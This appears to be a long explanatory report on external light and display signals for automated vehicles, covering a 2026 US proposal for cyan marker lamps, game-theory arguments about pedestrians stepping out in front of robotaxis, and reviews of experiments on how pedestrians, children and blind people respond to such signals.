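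Suppose a robotaxi stops at an informal crossing because its software can't predict what a pedestrian will do. The pedestrian waits, the robotaxi creeps forward and stops again, and the car behind runs into it. The crash report will describe a rear-end collision with a stopped vehicle. That is accurate, and the following driver may well be legally at fault, but anyone searching the data for right-of-way problems won't find this one.

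Tran and colleagues describe the causes of the first known death of a pedestrian hit by an automated test vehicle, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as technical and procedural. Such findings are more useful for repairing a vehicle or correcting a company's procedures than for working out how often two road users misjudge each other, because investigators can examine software logs in detail but can ask a pedestrian what they thought only if the pedestrian survives.

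Crash reports also don't count the people who saw a signal and crossed safely, so on their own they can't show how often the signal misleads people. Like the usual near-miss measures, they leave out standoffs that end without contact.

The operators have most of the missing data. Their vehicles film the people around them, and a company can reconstruct when its software decided to yield and when the display changed. Adding the state of the display to each crash report would take one more line. For standoffs, a company could publish how often one of its vehicles and another road user both stood still for more than, say, five seconds with the way clear, and how often both then started at the same time.

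## The 2026 US proposal for cyan marker lamps

In October 2026, NHTSA proposed a rule for cyan marker lamps, which could soon become a standard light on automated vehicles. The steady blue-green lamps would shine while a vehicle drives itself. They signal only the driving mode, so a pedestrian could tell that a vehicle was driving itself but not whether it would stop.

### What NHTSA proposed

The agency announced the proposal on 23 October as an amendment to Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 108, the federal rule on vehicle lights and reflectors. The notice appeared in the Federal Register three days later, with comments due by 25 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). NHTSA has to consider those comments before it can issue a final rule. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To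 Signal Self-Driving Mode*, gives the layout in most detail:

- A vehicle may have four to eight lamps, with one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side.
- Each lamp sits at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and apart from other lights. A single front or rear lamp goes on the vehicle's centreline.
- The lamps shine steadily, and all of them switch on and off together.
- They may shine only while the automated system is driving and nobody aboard has to watch the road.
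- Manufacturers may not add more cyan lights along the body.

*The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* (O'Neill, 2026) describes the lights as on whenever the vehicle is in operation, but they would have to stay off if an operator must watch the road. A shuttle with such an operator, as the CityMobil2 shuttles probably had, would need to keep its lamps dark even while software steered and braked, so a dark lamp wouldn't prove that a human was driving.

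The proposal does not require companies to fit the lamps. NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and, according to EconoTimes, says it lacks enough information to require the lamps on all automated vehicles. It expects no regulatory costs, which is reasonable because the lamps are optional, but this leaves out any harm to pedestrians who misunderstand a lamp.

The agency has little published research to rely on. Of the 563 papers mainly about external signals that Tran and colleagues found, 28 dealt with the difference between automated and manual driving, 13 with familiarity or novelty, and ten with vehicles in real deployment or on-road testing. A company could supply much of the missing evidence by fitting lamps to half of its fleet. The vehicles would have to be chosen at random, because companies that choose the lamps may also differ in how their vehicles drive.

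The lamp proposal is part of a larger effort to adapt federal standards to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. In September 2025 NHTSA announced amendments to its standards on gear selection, windscreen clearing and lighting for these vehicles. It has since added mirrors, stability control and sun visors, and says that manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions once the work is complete. The lighting notice would also limit some requirements for turn-signal, hazard-light and headlight controls to vehicles that people can drive manually.

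Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, objects that the package suits Tesla, whose Cybercab has no steering wheel. Zoox would also gain, since its robotaxi has no steering wheel either. The objection concerns the control requirements more than the lamps, which any automated vehicle could carry.

### What a steady lamp leaves open

The lamp can influence a pedestrian only by showing that the vehicle belongs to a certain group, so its effect depends on what the pedestrian believes about that group.

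In the toy game, going is the pedestrian's better choice only if they think the chance that the vehicle will go is less than about 2 per cent.

A pedestrian who has heard that automated vehicles always stop will see a cyan lamp and cross, while one who relies on the Oslo shuttles' record at one pedestrian crossing will put the chance of the vehicle stopping at about 26 per cent and wait. An intent signal would give both pedestrians the same new information about this vehicle, but it wouldn't remove such differences entirely, because people must still believe it.

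People may also read the lamp as a yield signal. The light bands that researchers in Ulm, Leeds and Sydney tested were also cyan, and they pulsed when the vehicle was going to stop. Somebody who had learned the Ulm version could think a steady cyan lamp meant the vehicle would let them go first, especially from a distance or in a quick glance. The US proposal would not allow cyan lights to pulse or run along the body, so a company that wanted to use one of those designs in the United States would probably have to change its colour.

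*Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the proposal also covers trucks. The same colour would therefore appear on vehicles with very different stopping distances. The car in the Leeds example could stop from 48 km/h in about 16 metres, while a loaded truck that reacts as fast but brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 22. A pedestrian who has learned from robotaxis how late it is safe to step out would underestimate the truck's stopping distance by about six metres.

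### Stepping out in front of a vehicle that always stops

The best-known argument about such beliefs comes from *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), in which the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to analyse who yields at crosswalks. He argued that automated vehicles will be risk-averse, so pedestrians will be able to walk out in front of them with impunity. He expected this to make neighbourhoods friendlier to people on foot, but also to slow the vehicles down in cities and perhaps discourage people from using them.

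The toy game gives the same result when the players move in turn. If the pedestrian steps out first and the vehicle detects this, the vehicle gets −100 for going and −1 for waiting, so it waits. The pedestrian gets 0, the best payoff in the game, so a pedestrian who foresees this will always step out.

A human driver would face the same payoffs and also want to stop. Pedestrians can't be sure a human driver is looking, so they mostly don't step out. Let *r* be the chance that a vehicle fails to stop for someone who has stepped out. Stepping out is worth −100*r*, while staying on the kerb and letting the vehicle pass is worth −1. The pedestrian gains by stepping out if *r* is below 1 per cent. Millard-Ball's argument therefore depends on people believing that *r* is much lower for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

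Braking distance limits when that belief can be true. With the same hard braking as above, a car can stop in about 2.5 metres from 15 km/h but needs 16 metres from 48 km/h, so nobody can safely step out 10 metres in front of the faster car, however good its software is. The argument is therefore strongest in shared spaces and other slow streets, where a car can still stop if a pedestrian steps out late.

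The number of pedestrians also matters. Suppose people arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, all of them step out, and the vehicle needs a gap of *T* seconds to pass. Its average wait is then (e^(λ*T*) − 1)/λ − *T*. If it needs 4 seconds, it waits about 2 seconds when 12 people cross per minute, 9 seconds when 30 do, and 50 seconds when 60 do. A vehicle that always gives way therefore loses little time on a quiet street but may barely move in a busy square.

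An operator could try to discourage people from walking out in front of its vehicles by programming them to drive past anyone waiting at the kerb and brake only for people already in the road. This would probably make things worse, because pedestrians would learn that they get a turn only by walking out.

### A lamp among human drivers

In Millard-Ball's analysis, pedestrians have to know which vehicles will stop for them. On a street with both automated and human-driven cars, a marker lamp would let them tell the two apart. Many robotaxis are already easy to recognise by their sensors or shape, so the lamp would matter most on automated cars that look ordinary.

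An example with invented numbers shows that the lamp can cause collisions or prevent them. Suppose an automated vehicle fails to stop for someone who steps out in 0.1 per cent of cases and a human driver in 2 per cent. Pedestrians know these figures and step out whenever the risk is below 1 per cent. These are the expected collisions in 10,000 encounters:

| Automated share of traffic | No lamps | Lamps on all automated vehicles | Lamps on half of them |
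|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0 (risk 1.62 per cent, so everyone waits) | 2 | 1 |
| 70 per cent | 67 (risk 0.67 per cent, so everyone steps out) | 7 | 67 |

When automated vehicles are rare, pedestrians who can't tell them from human-driven ones wait for every vehicle. Marker lamps give them a reason to step out in front of the automated ones, a few of which don't stop. When automated vehicles are common, pedestrians without lamps get used to stepping out, sometimes in front of a human-driven vehicle. Lamps then help by showing them which vehicles to wait for.

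This benefit disappears if only half of the automated vehicles have lamps. When 70 per cent of vehicles are automated, more than half of those without a lamp are automated too. The average risk of stepping out in front of an unlit vehicle is then 0.98 per cent, just under the limit, so pedestrians again step out in front of every vehicle. The result is sensitive to the numbers, and real pedestrians do not calculate risk this way. But an optional lamp does become less useful as automated vehicles spread, because a missing lamp becomes weaker evidence that a person is driving.

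Making the lamps optional also lets companies decide according to their own interests. In the toy game, a vehicle loses nothing if it passes a waiting pedestrian and loses 1 if it has to stop. A robotaxi operator worried about pedestrians taking advantage of its vehicles could leave the lamps off. A carmaker whose cars have a person in the driver's seat has more reason to fit them, since a police officer could then see why that person was reading.

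### How people treat vehicles they know are automated

The evidence so far suggests that people are more likely to be cautious around automated vehicles than to exploit them. Nearly everybody crossed as usual in front of the Stanford car, which had stickers identifying it as autonomous, and people rarely tested the CityMobil2 shuttles on purpose.

Experiments with labelled vehicles have also found that people are cautious. In *Interactions between cyclists and automated vehicles* (2020), Hagenzieker and colleagues showed 35 people photographs of cars from a cyclist's point of view, some with a sign or sticker identifying them as automated. Participants were no more confident that the labelled cars had noticed them. In *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality* (2019), Núñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues found that people who recognised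 a vehicle as automated were less inclined to cross in front of it. But the researchers did not control who recognised it, and those who did may have been more careful observers in general.

Both experiments recorded what people said they would do, and neither gave them much chance to learn how automated vehicles behave. Millard-Ball's argument is about people who have already learned this, so first reactions can't refute it. A better test would follow the same pedestrians for months on a street with many automated vehicles.

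The Oslo study came closest to testing Millard-Ball's argument, since it covered a whole season, and its camera footage showed little change in behaviour. But the argument assumes a vehicle that reliably stops, and the Oslo shuttles often failed to yield. Tran and colleagues cite other field studies that found signs of the behaviour Millard-Ball expected, including honking at automated vehicles and "griefing", which means harassing or obstructing them on purpose. These studies show that some people do this, but not whether a lamp would make it more common.

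### Lamps and rules outside the proposal

The US specification draws on SAE J3134, a voluntary standard for marker lamps from the engineering body SAE International. SAE published the first version in 2019, two years after Ford's van in Arlington used a steady white light for the same purpose. Potter traces the idea to Mercedes-Benz, but that company tested its turquoise lights in California and Nevada later, between 2023 and 2025.

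The Mercedes lights belonged to Drive Pilot, a system that drives in dense motorway traffic while a person stays in the driver's seat, ready to take control again. The lights' record there could show whether other drivers behave differently around a marked car, for example by cutting in more often. It would show nothing about plazas or informal crossings, because pedestrians don't cross motorways.

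Tran and colleagues find that binding rules on external signals are still rare internationally. The UN's vehicle-regulation body, the standards organisation ISO and NHTSA have begun to discuss such signals, mostly to avoid confusion with existing traffic signals, keep the new signals visible in different conditions and prevent misunderstandings.

A UN working party has drafted a global technical regulation for automated driving systems, and NHTSA asked the American public to comment on it in 2026 to help form the US position. Such a regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly, and countries that vote for it still have to bring it into their own law.

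ISO has addressed the content of signals in more detail. Its technical report ISO/TR 23049:2018 and specification ISO/PAS 23735:2025 cover visual communication from automated vehicles to other road users, including signals about what a vehicle is about to do. Both are guidance, so a company that follows them must still check whether national lighting law allows its design.

According to Potter, Chinese authorities are studying ways to identify vehicles with higher levels of automation. Such identification would also be a mode signal.

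| Rule or document | Status | Mode signal | Intent signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Proposed in October 2026, optional | Steady cyan lamps | No provision |
| SAE J3134 | Voluntary standard | Specifies the lamp | Not covered |
| Mercedes lights in California and Nevada | Tested 2023–2025 | Turquoise lights | Not covered |
| ISO/TR 23049 and ISO/PAS 23735 | Guidance without legal force | Covered | Covered |
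| UN talks | Under discussion | Under discussion | Under discussion |
| China | Under study | Under study | No rule reported |

The lack of a provision for intent signals doesn't amount to a ban. The current US standard prohibits extra lamps only if they impair the effectiveness of the required ones, and Waymo's roof displays already show icons that warn of people crossing. A US company could therefore try out an intent signal on its own, as long as the signal didn't interfere with the required lights and, under the proposal, wasn't cyan. But each company would choose its own colours and patterns, and pedestrians would have to learn each fleet's signals separately. NHTSA would be standardising the marker lamp, which gives pedestrians the least information about who goes first, and leaving intent signals, which are more useful and more dangerous, to individual manufacturers.

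## The dispute over whether external signals are needed

Robotaxi companies have fitted lights and displays to their vehicles, and regulators are starting to write rules for them, but researchers still disagree about whether AVs need them. De Winter and Dodou, at Delft University of Technology, set out both sides in 2022. They give three arguments against signals:

- Pedestrians already go by the vehicle's movement, so removing the driver leaves no gap to fill.
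- Designers have proposed dozens of signals and agreed on none of them.
- Signals can distract people, confuse them or make them over-reliant.

They also give five arguments in favour:

- A signal can show what a vehicle plans to do before its movement does.
- Pedestrians say they want signals.
- Signals have other uses, such as showing that a vehicle is driving itself or has detected someone.
- Eye contact with drivers matters, so removing the driver does leave a gap.
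- People misread vehicle movement, and crashes follow.

They reach no verdict.

### Whether a missing driver leaves a gap

Lee and colleagues' finding that gestures are rare supports the view that external signals have nothing to replace. De Winter and Dodou respond with evidence about where pedestrians look. In a parking garage, a head-mounted eye tracker showed that 36 people often glanced at drivers, though they also looked at wheels and the backs of cars. In an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues (2022), participants held down a key for as long as they felt it was safe to cross in front of a car. Eye contact had a strong effect when the car was slowing down or waiting, but it had no effect while the car was far away and didn't persuade people to cross in front of a car that was driving off.

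Both sides can be right, because movement settles most encounters and the driver's face matters in the few seconds when movement is ambiguous. The robotaxi standoffs that Brown and colleagues studied happen in those seconds, after the vehicle has stopped. But this doesn't prove that a light band can do what a driver's look does, since a driver looks at one person and everyone in front of the vehicle can see the light band.

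### The crash argument

De Winter and Dodou take their crash figures from Habibovic and Davidsson (2012), who analysed accidents across Europe. In 36 of 56 crashes at intersections (64 per cent), the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. Uttley and colleagues quote 70 per cent from the same work. With only 56 crashes, the true share could be about 51 to 76 per cent.

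In their abstract, de Winter and Dodou describe this as a large portion of "pedestrian-vehicle accidents". However, only 20 of the 56 victims were pedestrians, and the rest were cyclists. They don't say how many of the people who misjudged the situation were on foot.

Some victims wrongly believed that the driver had seen them and would adjust, while others mistimed their crossing. A signal might help the first group, if they noticed that it was off, but it would do little for the second. De Winter and Dodou themselves name another remedy, building AVs that detect people reliably and slow down for them. The figures show that misjudgement is common in crashes with human drivers, which is a reason to make AVs easier to predict but not evidence that a light is the best way to do that.

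Changing how the vehicle moves isn't an easy solution either. Sripada and colleagues (2021) showed 1,104 people animated clips of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian made people somewhat more likely to expect a stop, but few understood it as a message. Many thought the car was reacting to their presence, or that a driver or a machine had made an error. A similar shift worked well at the narrow passages in the Munich simulator, where it opened or closed a gap that the other driver wanted to use, but it has no such obvious meaning at a kerb.

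### Earlier decisions and their price

The main evidence that signals can improve on ordinary driving comes from a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues (2019), in which participants held a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching AV. The AV began to brake 35 metres away and stopped 7.5 metres away. It had a front brake light, a smile, the word WALK, a moving light strip or no signal. The signal changed when the AV was 50, 35 or 20 metres away.

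All four signals made people feel safe sooner, and the gain was largest at 50 metres, before the braking began. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", because human drivers have few ways to show that they are about to slow down. Of the 28 participants, 23 ranked having no signal as the worst option.

The gain is largest at 50 metres because the vehicle's movement does not yet show what it will do, and for the same reason nobody can check the signal against that movement. The Leeds experiment on false signals showed that this can be dangerous.

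Safety also depends on whether a signal keeps people from crossing when the vehicle isn't going to stop. Two reviews describe the same experiment differently on this point. De Winter, who took part in the experiment, writes with Dodou that the signals made people feel less safe in front of an AV that kept its speed. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, Rouchitsas and Alm (2019) report that the signals made no difference in that case. If they are right, the signals got people moving sooner but did not stop anyone from crossing at the wrong moment, so the benefit was to traffic flow.

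### What 620 publications agree on

Tran and colleagues asked whether a decade of research had brought agreement. They searched four databases on 9 July 2025 and found 2,400 records, or 1,961 after removing duplicates. They excluded 1,321 based on title and abstract and another 128 after reading the full text. They then added 108 papers from the reference lists of earlier reviews to the remaining 512, for a total of 620 papers from 2014 to 2025.

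The first author screened the records twice and coded all the papers by hand, using a document-analysis tool to catch omissions. A second author checked a random tenth of the screening. The review excluded preprints, theses and anything not in English, so it probably missed much of the Chinese experience with robotaxis.

To see what the field agrees on, the team compared the 55 reviews and taxonomies in the collection. These mostly favour simple visual cues that make the vehicle's intent clear, and they prefer messages that describe the vehicle to messages that instruct the pedestrian. They still disagree about several basic matters:

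- **Necessity.** Some researchers think signals must replace the driver's social cues, and others think movement is enough except in special cases.
- **Colour.** Many recommend cyan because it has no fixed meaning in traffic, but de Winter and Dodou note that some shades of it look green.
- **Message.** Some experiments favour showing what the vehicle intends, and others favour advice or a sign that it has detected someone.
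- **Form.** Light strips need learning, text depends on language, and sounds get lost in noise.

The agreement among the 55 reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviews of one field draw on many of the same experiments. Tran and colleagues cite Rouchitsas and Alm's 2019 review of 20 studies for the claim that vehicles with signals consistently do better than vehicles without them.

Displays that describe what the vehicle is doing can also be more distracting than displays that tell people what to do. In the multi-lane experiment by Ye and colleagues, "Braking" and "Driving" misled fewer people than "Walk" and "Stop" but took up more of their attention. Participants looked longer at the display on the vehicle they were dealing with, and their gaze wandered more to vehicles in the other lane, which had no displays.

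Tran and colleagues propose asking when a signal is needed, for whom, and in what form, rather than simply whether signals are needed. They expect signals to matter more in shared spaces and other ambiguous places, and less where rules are clear or people are used to automated vehicles. This is plausible, but so far the direct evidence on shared spaces comes mostly from small virtual reality experiments.

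### Why nobody can simply average the results

Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis, which would have combined the effect sizes from many experiments into one estimate and given more weight to the precise ones. They decided against it because researchers used the same name for measures that they took in different ways, the settings ranged from virtual reality to public roads, and many papers did not report effect sizes.

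Two experiments described earlier show the problem. At the virtual Marineterrein, where the signals came on too late to matter, the green figure changed people's starting time by 0.06 seconds. In Wilbrink and Oehl's experiment, the path shown in the glasses saved 2.4 seconds. The average of the two, about 1.2 seconds, is far from both results.

Researchers could still pool a narrow set of similar experiments, such as those in which one pedestrian wearing a headset meets one yielding car. That would give a precise answer, but only for the situation in which a signal is least likely to cause harm.

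### From many designs to a few permitted lights

Tran and colleagues describe the development and adoption of external signals as a funnel. Operators have put only a few of the many proposed designs into service, and regulators permit or specify even fewer.

UN Regulation No. 149 allows vehicles to project only white symbols onto the road, which would exclude the green zebra at the Marineterrein and PaveFlow's cyan strip wherever the regulation applies. Singapore requires AVs to carry distinctive lighting that shows they are driving themselves, and China drafted a standard for marker lamps in 2023.

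Tran and colleagues see this narrowing as a form of convergence. But researchers have converged on signals that show intent, while the rules written specifically for AVs mostly cover signals that show the driving mode. Regulators have good reasons for this, since a mode signal is easier to define and can't wrongly indicate that the vehicle will stop. But we can learn little from their choice about whether intent signals work.

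### Why the method changes the answer

Rouchitsas and Alm sorted the 20 studies they reviewed by method. The seven that used virtual reality all had results in favour of signals. The eight that used videos, pictures or animations on a screen had mostly favourable results, and the five with physical prototypes had mixed results. In one of these five, Clamann and colleagues (2017) put a display on the grille of a car that seemed to drive itself. The display did not change how quickly people decided to cross, and most participants said they had relied on the car's distance and speed.

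Signals affected behaviour in all seven virtual reality studies but in only three of the five prototype studies. If the two studies that found no effect were distributed at random among the 12, both would be prototype studies about 15 per cent of the time, so the difference could be due to chance. Later work strengthens the case for a real difference, because pedestrians in several road trials did not notice the signals at all.

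Rouchitsas and Alm suggest that people are more careful on real roads and that the prototype studies relied on ratings, which are less reliable than reaction times. The first reason is sound, but the second doesn't fit well, because ratings usually make signals look more effective than they are, and Clamann and colleagues found no benefit when they measured decision times.

Participants' prior knowledge probably matters more. Two teams tested moving light bars in parking areas on cars that appeared to drive themselves. Hensch and colleagues (2019) interviewed passers-by, who mostly found the lights incomprehensible and felt safer with a human-driven car than with the AV, with or without a signal. The trained participants in the car-park test by Habibovic and colleagues felt as safe with the signal on as with a human-driven car. The lights and places also differed, so training may not explain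 the whole gap.

Recruitment can have a similar effect. Of the 45 people in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, 35 were transport researchers or practitioners, who are unlikely to be as confused by a light on a car as other pedestrians.

Many experiments also include only vehicles that yield. Colley and colleagues did this on purpose, because a slowing vehicle is hard to interpret and a signal should help most in that case. But when every vehicle stops, setting off is always the right decision, so anything that makes people set off sooner counts as an improvement, even a signal that makes them careless.

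Another problem is that ratings can improve when behaviour doesn't, as happened with the pedestrians and cyclists in that experiment. How long participants looked at the AV was also almost unrelated to how well they said they understood it (a correlation of 0.03).

### Several pedestrians and several vehicles

Most experiments have put one pedestrian in front of one AV. Only 43 of the 563 papers that Tran and colleagues count as mainly about external signals deal with several pedestrians or several vehicles. An earlier review, *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024), collected 54 papers that discuss interactions among several road users. Thirty discuss whom a signal is meant for, 15 mention too much information, and 14 mention danger from other lanes. These counts measure how many papers raise each problem, not how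 often it occurs. Only 16 of the papers tested anything with several road users, 11 of them in virtual reality and one on public roads.

The clearest result is that a signal meant for one pedestrian can affect another. Dey and colleagues (2021) tested four designs with two pedestrians present. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) recounts that yield messages that didn't single anyone out made participants more willing to cross, even when the car was stopping for the other person. Conversely, in a shared-space experiment that Tran, Parker and Tomitsch cite, most participants noticed the light signal but didn't assume it was for them, although nobody else was there.

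Signals can slow people down when there are several vehicles. Holländer and colleagues found that projected crossings made people wait longer in the first lane until the second was clear. In a simulation of mixed traffic by Mahadevan and colleagues, people were more cautious around vehicles without signals, which somewhat eases the concern that AV signals will make people forget about human drivers. However, the "Walk" sign tested by Ye and colleagues had the opposite effect.

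Designers have proposed combining the vehicles' messages so that a pedestrian gets one message for the whole road. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists displays in the kerb, augmented-reality glasses and phones as ways to do this. Colley and colleagues have also tried a vehicle that adapts its message to the rest of the traffic. All of these need information about every approaching vehicle, and a human driver can still change their mind.

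### Children, older people and blind people

Thirty of the 563 papers deal with age and 11 with disability. Charisi and colleagues (2017) showed children aged 7 to 10 pictures of vehicles with various signals and asked who had the right of way. The children did best with traffic lights, traffic signs and drawings of children holding GO or STOP placards, and worst with a vehicle that had human features. They also understood red, green and orange better than purple and blue. Designers prefer cyan because it has no fixed meaning in traffic, but that may make it a poor choice for young children. However, a green light on a car looks like a traffic light, and children may take it to apply to the whole road.

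There is little evidence about older people. In a virtual-reality experiment by Deb and colleagues (2018), people over 30 found signals more useful than younger participants did, but everyone aged 40 or over was in a single group. Hensch and colleagues included people aged 65 to 77, but showed them only videos.

A light doesn't help a blind pedestrian. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with visual impairments preferred clear speech to other kinds of signal. Deb and colleagues tested a spoken "safe to cross" message, which gave some of the shortest crossing times, while a horn made people slower than no signal. Their participants could see the car, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well speech works on its own.

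Like any instruction, a spoken "safe to cross" covers only the vehicle that announces it, and a blind pedestrian can't look to see whether another car is coming. Messages from several AVs can also overlap. In one experiment with two AVs, spoken messages made people feel safer and reduced their mental workload, but when both vehicles arrived at once, some people heard only one message or an echo.

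Tran and colleagues compare the dispute with an older one about pedestrian crossings that make sounds for blind people. In the United States, even the major organisations of blind people disagreed about whether such crossings were necessary, and the debate eventually moved on to where to install them, for whom and with what sounds. The comparison is useful, but the sound at a crossing is tied to a red light for all the traffic. A single AV cannot control other traffic, so speech from a vehicle is a poor substitute for the controlled crossings that blind campaigners want back.

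### A questionnaire with 223 questions

Rouchitsas and Alm called for standard test procedures in 2019, and the international standards body ISO registered a project on evaluation methods in 2021. In the most detailed recent proposal, *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2026) score a design with 223 questions in seven categories: standardisation, cost, accessibility, ease of understanding, constant communication, positioning and readability.

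Some of the categories fill gaps. For positioning, a computer simulation shows which parts of a vehicle people can see from the pavement, from oncoming cars and from behind. The readability questions cover lighting from a moonless night to full sun, as well as rain and fog. The accessibility questions cover colour blindness, dyslexia, seizures and hearing loss.

Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon tried the method on the four signals from De Clercq and colleagues' experiment and on a vehicle with no signal. They conclude that the best approach combines deliberately designed movement with well-placed text. However, this result depends on the scoring, which gives a design more points for communicating more kinds of information, although too much information is one of the main worries about streets with many AVs.

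None of the seven categories measures collisions, near misses or deadlocks. Ease of understanding is the share of people who know what a signal means after nine encounters. The pulsing light in the Leeds experiment would probably have scored well on this measure, although many people stepped into the road in response to it when it was wrong. An eighth category could count the people who step out when a vehicle signals that it will yield and then doesn't, and a ninth could measure how long people and vehicles wait for each other.
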